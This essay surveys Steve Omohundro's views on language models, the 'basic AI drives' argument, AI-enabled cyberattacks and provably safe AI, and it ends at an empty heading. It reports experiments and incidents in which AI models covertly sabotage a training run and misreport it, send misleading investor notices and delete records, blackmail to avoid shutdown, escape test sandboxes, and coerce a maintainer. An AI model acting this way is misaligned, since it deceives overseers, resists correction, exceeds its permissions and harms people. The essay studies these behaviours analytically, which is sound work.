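# Steve Omohundro's views on large language models and AI risk after ChatGPT

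## What does Omohundro think large language models can and cannot do?

Steve Omohundro, born in 1959, is an American computer scientist who has warned about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since the 2000s. He has degrees in physics and mathematics from Stanford and a doctorate in physics from Berkeley. He later taught computer science at the University of Illinois and worked as a research scientist at Meta, and he now heads Beneficial AI Research, an organisation devoted to making AI safe, according to the biography accompanying London Futurists' podcast interview *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro*. In December 2024 he shared the Future of Life Award with Batya Friedman and the late James Moor, two founders of computer ethics. The press release in Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) describes his work as foundational to understanding AI safety.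 The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, and its president, Max Tegmark, had already written a paper with Omohundro, which is the subject of the institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023).

Omohundro has said a lot about large language models (LLMs) since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer, reason and act. He thinks these models have serious flaws in their reasoning but will soon be capable enough to be dangerous. He bases his worry about danger on an argument that predates the models.

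### The basic AI drives

Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. He retold its central idea in StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro* (2024), an episode of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast that came out on 13 December 2024. For the first half of his forty years in the field, he said, he had thought of AI as an unalloyed good. Then, about twenty years before the interview, he began to ask what would happen once AIs could reason about what to do. (The London Futurists biography puts the idea earlier, in his Illinois years.)

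His example was an AI whose only goal is to win games of chess. More computing power would let it search more moves, and copies of itself could play more games. If someone switched it off, it would win nothing, and if someone rewrote its goal, it would no longer try to win at chess. A machine that can work this out therefore has a reason to gather resources, copy itself, and stop people from turning it off or changing it, even though nobody instructed it to. Omohundro calls these drives basic because the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

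The argument assumes a machine that can foresee consequences and has some way of acting on them, but not one that is conscious or hostile. Omohundro illustrated this in *Regulating AGI*, a 2025 essay for the Windfall Trust's newsletter, with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo pursues a goal but threatens nobody, because it can only place stones on a board.

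On StarTalk he added that the AIs of twenty years ago could not act on such drives, but "we're about to have those in the next probably year or two." Two years from the episode's release is December 2026.

### Four advances and a diagnosis

Omohundro gives his fullest account of how AI reached this point in the Windfall Trust essay, where he counts four advances. The first is deep learning, which he dates from 2012, when a network called AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable parameters, outperformed its rivals at recognising images and showed that researchers could train such networks on consumer graphics chips. The second is language models. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI published "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as its size, training data and computation grow. After ChatGPT, every other lab copied its training method, which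 was to train on human text, fine-tune on instructions, then adjust the model according to how people rate its answers.

The third advance Omohundro describes is reasoning models. Google researchers showed in 2022 that a model does better when it writes out intermediate steps, which uses more computation when it answers. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Omohundro cites work suggesting that such training, if it goes on long enough, can produce abilities the underlying model lacked, which some researchers had doubted. The fourth advance is agents, which are reasoning models inside software that lets them search the web, run code and keep notes. He says their two big successes so far are writing research reports and writing software.

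Omohundro anticipated some of this. In an August 2020 article on "personal AI", he noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2 and yet showed a wide range of new behaviours. In a May 2021 lecture, given while he was at Facebook, he argued that the future belonged to "generative" models, which represent the process that produces the data, rather than to networks that only map inputs to predictions. The field did move towards generative models, but he had also hoped they could be compact and directly interpretable, and the large language models that came to dominate the field are neither.

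By 2025 he was more critical. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive judgement ("System 1") from slow deliberation ("System 2"), and Omohundro writes that LLMs mainly mimic the first, while the labs hope that better agent software will enable the second. This is slightly at odds with his third advance, since reasoning models get their results by working through a problem at length. He offers no test for distinguishing real deliberation from a good imitation, so the claim is best read as a rough description.

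Omohundro sorts the history of AI into two traditions. "Neat" AI works by explicit logic, and its first product was the Logic Theorist of 1956, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. "Scruffy" AI learns from examples, beginning with the Perceptron of 1957, a simple artificial neural network that learned to recognise images. The neat tradition could never capture the subtleties of language or vision at scale. He argues that deep learning succeeded at this, and advanced as fast as it did, because precise logical rules did not hold it back. He blames the same freedom for three faults of LLMs: "hallucinations" (confident inventions), faulty reasoning, and an inability to carry out plans over long periods.

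Omohundro's preferred remedy is to combine neural networks with formal systems. The neural network supplies intuition and suggests steps, and the formal system rejects any step that does not follow logically. His main example is AI theorem proving. The two best provers he knew of in 2025 solved 88.9% and 92.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of formally stated mathematics problems.

The claim about long plans is the part of Omohundro's diagnosis that has held up worst. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that runs a profitable office shop, a job that consists largely of following through over time. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into another company's systems (Fortune, 2026). A system that loses track of its plan after a few steps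 would not do that. It is also hard to credit the improvement to the cure he prescribed, because it came in language models with ordinary tools, without a theorem prover checking each step of the plan. He could fairly answer that some of those tools, such as code interpreters, are themselves small neat systems, because a program either runs or fails. Still, if the lack of logical constraint were the whole cause, the fault should have persisted longer than it did.

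Omohundro's own figures for theorem provers indicate that combining neat and scruffy approaches had already worked in mathematics when he wrote, so faulty reasoning was never a fixed limit there. Outside mathematics, models can still be unreliable. In one experiment by Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused to send investors a misleading notice in one run but sent it in another run of the same scenario. Models also still make things up, as the incident with the Philadelphia police described below shows.

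### Tools without agency

On StarTalk, Omohundro also traced sycophancy to the way developers train these models. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. Flattery gets high ratings, so the model learns to tell users that their questions are brilliant. It needs no plan to do this, unlike the chess machine, which plans a harmful act because the act serves its goal. A model can therefore behave as the drives would lead it to, but for unrelated reasons, which matters for interpreting the experiments below.

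In the same interview, he said that if he were king of the world, AIs would be "only tools to help humans solve human problems", with no agency and no control over large systems. Asked about building conscious machines, he said that humanity might want to do so in the long run but is nowhere near able to handle them now. He admitted that keeping AIs as tools would be hard, since many systems "will want to take over things", and said that this was why he was working on technology to keep them limited.

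He has not always drawn the line there. The "personal AI" that Omohundro championed in 2020 was a full agent. It would model its owner's values, look for bargains, negotiate contracts and act as the owner's proxy with other agents, and he expected its effects to be profoundly positive. He wrote that twelve years after the drives paper, so he can't have thought then that the drives ruled out every kind of agent. By 2025 his position had shifted again, or at least softened. The Windfall Trust essay assumes that every major lab is building agents and calls for infrastructure that confines what they can do, as the Go board confines AlphaGo. He proposes checking actions with mathematical proofs that they obey stated rules.

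Something close to the personal AI that Omohundro discussed in 2020 now exists, and experience with it so far gives some support to his more cautious view of 2024. OpenClaw is software that gives an AI agent broad permissions and tools for personal use. Lynch and colleagues report that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

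But obedience has its own dangers, so the tools-only position looks incomplete. In the investor scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, the fictional founder of a start-up that is closing down. Marcus asks it to notify investors of a final payout based on $180,000. The company's files include an instruction from its lawyer not to send any notice until she approves the figure, and a record of a $35,000 transfer to Marcus. In the run the researchers describe most fully, the model sent notices to all 11 investors, drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the transfer, and deleted the line recording the transfer. It balked only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Until then it had behaved as a tool should, and the harm came from the man using it, so taking away its agency would not prevent this kind of harm.

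### Have the drives appeared in language models?

The most direct evidence on shutdown comes from simulations. An earlier study in the same line of research found in 2025 that models from across the industry would, in some experimental scenarios, blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Omohundro predicted this behaviour for the chess machine.

In the 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as the research agent on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent's message history shows that it has objected twice and that the project leader has restricted its posting rights and closed the matter. The training run is already in the queue. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team, who would just restart it, and that it should "intervene subtly." It found that the training program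 would load any file in a certain folder without checking it, and it planted a file full of zeros there. The run finished normally but changed nothing. Gemini reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked it directly.

The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another model sort the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, by making an unauthorised backup of the model. The other ten models never covertly sabotaged the work in 200 runs, though many interfered openly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

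This is good evidence that current models can do the kind of thinking the drives require. In its reasoning, Gemini recognized that the direct route was closed, looked for another and considered whether to hide it. It is much weaker evidence that the models have the drives. The researchers wrote the objection into the agent's history, so the scenario supplied the motive, which concerned the welfare of a model under training, not the agent's own survival or share of resources. They also looked for failures and adjusted the scenario until they found them, which is why they warn against treating the rates as a ranking. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Covert sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8), but these numbers are too small to show much about whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

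The differences between models fit poorly with Omohundro's claim, made on StarTalk, that "basically any AI" with simple goals will want these things. Whether a model sabotages in secret seems to depend heavily on which company trained it and how. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail behaviour seen in the original tests. A defender of the drives would reply that the argument is about agents that pursue a goal consistently, which today's models don't, and that a model may learn to pass a known test without losing the tendency behind it. These replies may be right, but they make the claim hard to check against any existing model.

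The real incidents of July 2026 are closer to his mechanism than the sabotage is. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. According to Fortune, the news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet. All of this happened during tests of hacking skill. The models broke into real systems because doing so helped them with the exercise, much as the chess machine would take over computers to play better chess, though on a smaller scale.

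It stayed small, however. Anthropic judged that the models in its three cases never strayed from the exercises they had been given, did not try to coordinate with other agents and did not conceal evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task, which is close to the opposite of what one would expect from a drive for self-preservation. But when the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. It seems fair to call this recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task, which is dangerous enough. Omohundro's forecast about ability came true within his two years, but outside simulations, nobody has yet caught a language model gathering resources or copying itself to serve a longer-term goal of its own.

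Some incidents that sound like examples of Omohundro's drives have little to do with them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, but a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The message claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's October report saying that its instructions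 ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model hallucinated a claim and submitted it, which fits Omohundro's diagnosis of scruffy AI far better than his theory of drives.

The same report describes Claude models that exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. This again looks like taking whatever helps with the task. In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This is a crude form of the AlphaGo solution, because it limits what the models can reach instead of relying on them to restrain themselves.

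## Why does he expect AI to bring cyberattacks and mass manipulation?

Cutting a model off from the internet protects the outside world only if the barrier has no holes, and the barrier around OpenAI's models had a hole in July 2026. Omohundro thinks almost everything modern societies depend on has similar holes, and most of his warnings since 2023 start from that belief.

### The vulnerability argument

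*Provably Safe AI* (2024), a plan for safer infrastructure that Omohundro wrote with Ben Goldhaber, describes power grids, phone networks and internet services as very vulnerable to accidents and attacks. They write that present security "barely keeps human attackers at bay."

On LessWrong, an online forum, Omohundro argued that sophisticated attacks are held back because they take great skill, which still few people have. He expected AI to end that shortage, with attack systems that know every published flaw and the latest tricks for fooling people, and that can use professional tools for taking programs apart. Attackers already hunt for flaws by "fuzzing", feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. Omohundro wrote in the Windfall Trust essay that an AI version could adapt as it goes, learn from experience and share its findings with other AIs worldwide. He also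 saw no way to keep such systems from criminals, since anyone can download and retrain an open model, and he asked how long it would be before teenage hackers could get one through file-sharing.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote in *Provably safe systems* that malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities wherever there is no mathematical proof of safety. Omohundro uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with a thinking ability comparable to a human's. In a 2024 comment, he extended the claim to any software, hardware or social system that people build without proofs.

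When sceptics pressed him, Omohundro pointed to that summer's news. Expert hackers had found flaws in voting machines too late to fix them, even after decades of work to secure the machines. "Sinkclose", a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006, allowed infections so deep that the owner might have to throw the computer away. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed Windows computers around the world. He put the damage from the crash at $5 billion in one comment and more than $10 billion in another.

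Sinkclose and the voting machines are good evidence that serious flaws can survive for years in products that experts have examined. The CrowdStrike case shows how much damage a single failure can do, but because it wasn't an attack, it isn't evidence about whether AI will find ways to break into systems.

An old objection is that software has become reliable without formal proof. The computer scientist Tony Hoare asked in 1996 how this had happened. According to Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, many people in the 1980s thought programs could not get much bigger without formal proofs, since any bug might bring down the whole system, but programs kept growing and the proofs never caught on. Omohundro partly accepts this objection. He grants that testing works well in ordinary use, where engineers can estimate how often a program will fail and fix the bugs they find. But an attacker looks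 for the one strange input that nobody tried, so a low average failure rate and thirty years of reliable software are weak evidence that a program will withstand a tireless attacker.

That is a good reply, but it doesn't fully establish his conclusion. A system without a safety proof may have no flaw worth exploiting, or other barriers may protect it. Omohundro tries to support the conclusion with Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to mean that any safety property a system has must have a proof. But the theorem covers only what follows from stated axioms, and even if he is right that a proof must exist, the system can be safe before anyone writes it down. His conclusion therefore depends on the empirical assumptions that complex systems are almost never safe by accident and that AI attackers will find nearly every flaw.

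### Where does $71 trillion come from?

The lack of security proofs, Omohundro writes in the Windfall Trust essay, has cost humanity more than $71 trillion. He gives no derivation.

A plausible starting point is a series of estimates by the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry body. It put the cost of poor software to the US economy at $2.41 trillion for 2022, as Security Magazine reported. At that rate, the United States would take about 29 years to reach $71 trillion. If losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world would take less than eight. So a total of that order is plausible. The estimates are uncertain, though. *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) also cites an American government estimate from 2002 of $60 billion a year, a fortieth of the 2022 figure. Software use grew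 a great deal in those twenty years, but the two bodies probably weren't counting the same things.

The larger problem is that the total may include losses that proofs would not have prevented. *Poor Software Quality Costs Trillions. Yes, Trillions* (Cohen, 2021) summarises the consortium's 2020 report, which attributed $260 billion to unsuccessful software projects and $520 billion to poor quality in old systems, out of just over $2 trillion. The 2022 figure includes "technical debt", the cost of shortcuts that programmers have to work around later. A company that abandons a half-built payroll system loses its money whether or not anyone proved the code correct. If the $71 trillion rests on numbers like these, it is a rough estimate of the cost of bad software, and nobody knows how much of it proofs would have saved. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour formal methods, concede that the savings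 are hard to measure because prevented failures can't be counted.

### What AI has found so far

In 2025, Omohundro cited CyberGym as evidence that AI could find software flaws. He wrote that agents in this benchmark had discovered 15 previously unknown ones; the current version of the paper reports 34. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 real, since-repaired flaws from 188 software projects. It gave an AI agent the old code and a description of the flaw, and the agent had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. Agents found ten of the previously unknown flaws by accident while trying to reproduce known ones, and most of the others came from a deliberate search through 431 open-source projects.

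This was weak evidence for Omohundro's forecast that every system not proved secure will be hacked. The agents mostly solved the easier cases, the benchmark covers only mistakes in how programs handle memory, and crashing a program is far short of taking over a company's network. His forecast depended on the agents continuing to improve.

AI's hacking ability has since grown as he expected. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had reportedly identified thousands of unknown software flaws. The company held it back because the same ability could be used to attack critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking. The economist Mosk (2026) writes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that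 every AGI would be able to hack like the best humans. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending that network.

### Attackers or defenders?

Omohundro relies on *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), a review which concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the short term, though he also notes its caveat that a coordinated effort could shift the advantage to defenders. One reason the review gives is that almost every defensive ability can also be used to attack. A model that finds flaws for a program's owner can find them for an attacker, and a model that writes repairs can write malicious code. Attackers can also make mistakes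 and still succeed, as Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* points out, while defenders have to secure sprawling systems with high accuracy.

But a program's owner can also use AI to search it for flaws before releasing it, and one repair, once users install it, blocks every attacker who might have used that flaw. Whether this is enough depends on whether attackers or defenders have better tools and how quickly users install the repairs.

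Anthropic set up something close to a trial of this. Its Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared these firms, plus IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix them. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws and had no access to the model, switched to other companies' code.

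Mosk found no sign that attackers used the many disclosures as a list of targets. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and the share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and the total more than doubled, so the share had to fall by more than half. Mosk interprets the pattern as defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. That may well be right, but the safer conclusion is that the additional disclosures did no visible harm.

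Even so, these numbers fit poorly with Omohundro's 2024 claim that every existing flaw was likely to be exploited as open attack models advanced. Attackers leave the great majority of known flaws alone, and up to mid-2026 the new tools had not visibly changed that for the firms Mosk studied. His best defence is that defenders had Mythos Preview during this period and attackers didn't, and evaluators found that the Chinese models of the time were behind it. Defenders will lose that advantage if open models catch up, and firms in China and Russia never had it.

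Repairs also have to reach the people who need them. Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix but not when customers installed it. Updating a large company's software can take months or even years, according to interest.co.nz. Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study a published repair to find the original flaw, then target whoever has not installed it yet. Releasing repairs faster could therefore make things worse for the organisations slowest to install them. Galois, which sells formal-methods work and so has a stake in raising the alarm, reports that intruders used Claude and GPT models in an attempted attack on the water infrastructure of the Monterrey area in Mexico, which has more than five million people.

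Omohundro also worries that AI could defeat the mathematics behind encryption, which repairs would not fix. Quantum computers, if they work well enough, will break much of today's encryption, so the American standards agency NIST has been preparing replacements. On StarTalk in 2024, he warned that a group at Meta was using AI models to attack these new algorithms and had broken some of them. He explained on LessWrong that most cryptography rests on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and that if an assumption is false, every guarantee that depends on it fails. This also limits his own remedy, since "provably secure" often means secure only if the assumption holds. He accepts this and recommends making as few such assumptions as possible.

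### People as the weak point

Omohundro sees society's mechanisms as another layer that AI can exploit. In the 2024 discussion of his plan with Goldhaber, he said that voting, communication and banking were likely to be very vulnerable. He wrote that spam, fake images and videos, phishing and blackmail attempts were already overwhelming social media sites, and he expected the next year's AI agents to make hacking, impersonation and fake news much worse.

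Omohundro was worried about manipulation before ChatGPT. In his 2020 article on personal AI, he described how a recommender system might detect that a viewer is emotionally vulnerable to pictures of alcohol and show more of them because they get a stronger response. He also predicted that people who make fakes would eventually evade the software that detects them, so it would become essential to track where content comes from. At the time, he thought the remedy was a personal AI that filters what its owner sees. By 2025 he also objected to keeping "humans in the loop" to supervise AI, partly because it makes those humans targets for manipulation, bribery and blackmail.

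In 2024 Omohundro argued that only AI-powered defences could match the speed and volume of AI-driven attacks, and that those defences need rules proved to be robust, or adversarial AIs will get round them. His point about volume is easy to agree with, because no human staff could read messages as fast as machines can write them.

The demand for proved rules is much harder to meet. "Nobody gets in without valid credentials" can be stated in mathematics, but nobody has yet stated "Nobody deceives the reader" that way, and it may be impossible. A critic who had worked on provable security in cryptography raised this problem with Omohundro, recalling that researchers in that field took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. Omohundro replied with examples that have exact rules, such as voting procedures and prediction markets. The critic called that a much lower level of ambition,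 and Omohundro said it was only the initial stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy for persuasive bots has the same limit. They want media systems to require proof that participants are human. That would address impersonation by machines, but a verified human could still lie or paste in machine-written text. The evidence for mass manipulation is also weaker than the evidence for hacking. Omohundro argues from the number of fakes and cites no measurement of how many beliefs or votes they change. This hardly matters for phishing, because a criminal who sends a million messages needs only a few victims. But to swing an election, the messages have to persuade people, and their number alone isn't evidence that they do.

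### Waiting for a warning shot

In September 2024, the week OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Omohundro wrote on LessWrong that it might be the model he had been waiting for, one good enough at mathematics to make proofs of safety practical. He thought the same abilities would also help with cyberattacks and social manipulation, so hardening might become urgent sooner than many people expected. Society might then need "coarse protective measures" before it could build the infrastructure it ultimately wants.

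Omohundro told one critic he suspected that the big changes would not come until AI had caused disasters. He and Goldhaber built their strategy on this. They expected that if an AI-powered attack took down a power grid, the financial system or the phone network, citizens and politicians would demand secure replacements, and whoever had detailed designs ready would have great influence. They cited the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 29% chance of such a "warning shot" before 20 October 2026, and concluded that detailed plans over the next two years would be very valuable. Their proposals included small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system, that policymakers could examine beforehand and adopt when the crisis came. They advised against large building efforts with 2024 tools, because an AI might soon do in an afternoon what took a software team a year. One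 reader thought this too patient, since companies would already pay for tamper-resistant hardware and a working example would persuade more people than a set of principles.

The date has passed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a kind of warning, but it did not bring down a power grid or a bank. The reaction to Mythos Preview came earlier than Omohundro's theory allows. Anthropic restricted the model's release before any catastrophe, which is a clear example of a coarse protective measure. The chair of the Federal Reserve also warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model.

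The companies' use of the time was closer to Omohundro's expectations. With the model, they found and fixed flaws in their existing software, which is valuable but leaves the old designs in place. He wants to replace those designs, and the early alarm over Mythos Preview has not yet led to demand for that.

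## Can mathematical proof harden software and hardware in time?

As replacements, Omohundro wants programs and devices that come with a mathematical proof that they obey stated rules. He traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Such proofs never became normal practice because proving a program correct takes more mathematics than most programmers know, but he thinks AI will soon be able to do the mathematics.

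### How a program gets a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its formal specification, a precise statement of what it must do. For a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, the specification is that the result r must satisfy r ≥ a and r ≥ b, and must equal either a or b. The code returns a if a ≥ b, and otherwise returns b. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, then r = a, so r is at least as large as both numbers and equals one of them. Otherwise, b > a and r = b, and the same holds. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms that each step follows from the ones before it.

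Once the proof passes, the program is correct for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody would think to test, but only as the specification defines correctness. Without the requirement that r equal a or b, a program that returns |a| + |b| would also have a valid proof, because that sum is never smaller than either number. But the program usually wouldn't return the larger of the two.

Tegmark and Omohundro's case depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding a valid one can take an enormous search, while checking one takes time proportional to its length. The checker for MetaMath, a language for formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in full. A false step will fail the check even if the AI that wrote the proof is mistaken, malicious or far cleverer than its users. Their rule is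 therefore that AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, and that humans decide the specification with AI's help.

They also expected language models to be good at searching for proofs, because the models can suggest where to split a proof into smaller parts. If finding a proof of length 2n means going through about 2^(2n) candidates, splitting it into two halves cuts the number to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion.

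### A gate between the AI and the world

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for a secure device or program that carries out an action only when given a valid proof that the action obeys stated rules. The idea extends computer scientist George Necula's 1998 proposal for "proof-carrying code" from software to drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI.

Suppose an AI controls the inflow to a water tank whose level must stay between 10 and 90 centimetres. Each minute it chooses an inflow that raises the level by u, between 0 and 10 centimetres, while customers' use lowers it by d, which is unpredictable but always between 2 and 6 centimetres. A level of h therefore becomes h + u − d. The sensor reads 85 centimetres and is accurate to within 1, so the true level is between 84 and 86.

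If the AI proposes u = 5, the lowest possible next level is 84 + 5 − 6 = 83 and the highest is 86 + 5 − 2 = 89. Both are within the limits, so a proof exists and the gate opens the valve. If the AI proposes u = 8, the highest possible level is 86 + 8 − 2 = 92, which is over the limit. No valid proof exists, so the gate blocks the action, even though the tank would probably have been fine.

The gate also needs a fallback for when it blocks something. Here it could shut the valve whenever the level is above 50 and open it fully otherwise, which can never take the tank out of bounds within a minute. So if the level starts within the limits, it always stays there, provided the sensor and the customers behave as assumed. This holds regardless of how the AI chose 5 or whether it meant well.

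*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and described a wider family of proposals with the same structure. Omohundro, Tegmark and Goldhaber were among its co-authors. Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model (here, the equation for the level and the ranges for u and d), a safety specification (here, a level between 10 and 90) and a verifier that checks proposed actions against both. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

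### Can a proof cover the neural network itself?

The tank calculation used what Omohundro calls an enclosure, a range certain to contain the true value. Enclosures can be far too wide. His example is x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic takes the worst case for each x separately, so the lower bound is 0 − 1 and the upper bound is 1 − 0, which gives [−1, 1] although the answer is always 0. Splitting the input into n equal pieces narrows the range to [−1/n, 1/n], but no number of pieces narrows it to exactly 0. A theorem prover that can do algebra simplifies x − x to 0 in one step.

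He gave this example in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, his 2024 plan with Goldhaber, after a commenter objected that intervals in a real language model would grow too wide to rule anything out. Omohundro answered that advanced provers could find much tighter bounds. The commenter then raised a harder objection. Large models add up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, with small rounding errors, and an adversary who controlled those errors might be able to steer the model into something dangerous. If so, no prover could prove the tight bound, because it would be false.

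Omohundro accepted that bounding the behaviour of large neural networks may not be fruitful, but said that his approach doesn't need it. The AI must produce a simpler program or plan with a proof attached, and if it can't, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting." The commenter thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be cripplingly uncompetitive.

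Tegmark and Omohundro gave a partial answer in their paper. They argued that neural networks are unrivalled at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. People could therefore extract the algorithm as code, verify it, and deploy the code instead of the network. This is plausible for flying a rocket but remains a hope for a language model's general abilities. In November 2025 Tegmark still called it a conjecture that more intelligent networks have a larger share of knowledge that can be extracted. The objection about cost therefore has little force for the water tank, but it seems right for open-ended work such as research or answering email, where it is also unclear what the specification would be.

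### Below the digital layer

A proof about a program assumes that the chip works as intended. Omohundro's favourite counterexample is Rowhammer, a flaw in most computer memory chips. Memory cells sit in rows, and repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in its neighbours. Attackers can use this to discover cryptographic keys. The problem gets worse as chips get denser, and attackers have found ways around the fixes so far.

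Verifying the software would not reveal this, because the usual model of a computer assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Omohundro wants a model that includes the chip's electromagnetism and materials. AI could use it to identify dangerous memory access patterns, then rewrite programs into equivalent versions that provably never produce them. Chip companies already use formal methods heavily because mistakes in shipped chips are so expensive to fix, but he says they have mostly checked the digital circuits.

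The gate also has to withstand physical attack. Tegmark and Omohundro propose fitting devices with sensors for changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its cryptographic keys (zeroisation) so that whoever opens it cannot read its secrets or impersonate it. A laboratory machine might also destroy the dangerous material inside. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that this gives saboteurs a new way to disable the device, by triggering its sensors. They cite Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its chips, as an existing step in this direction, but it lacks the proofs against physical attack that they want.

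### The gap between symbols and the world

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that such proofs cannot deliver what Tegmark and Omohundro promise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, counts his essay as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson wrote that proofs are about symbols and that the world is not made of symbols. The Perseverance rover's engineers formally verified software for its landing on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not show that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer.

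If a burst pipe drained 30 centimetres a minute from the water tank, the tank would run dry, but the theorem would still be true of the model.

Dickson's hardest case is DNA. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argued, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, and the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. A biosafety board would sign the sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything unsigned. This design is sensible and doesn't require simulating a body. But it is a retreat from the 2023 paper, which described design AIs that would refuse to produce anything not "provably safe for humans", because the board would judge whether a sequence is safe rather than prove it.

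He conceded less about physics. He maintains that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have precise rules, based on those laws and on experiments, for building bridges that stand for centuries. He argues that AI could translate those rules into formal mathematics (autoformalization) and prove that each new design follows them. One commenter replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposes including the attacker in the model, but then somebody has to think of everything the attacker might do.

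Defenders of guaranteed safe AI make a more modest claim. Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's description of the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model must be conservative but need not be exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. The monitor would detect the burst pipe, but no valve setting would then save the tank. This is a reasonable way to build a safer chemical plant, but it falls well short of the "only path" to controllable AGI that the 2023 paper claimed.

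### Proving the wrong thing

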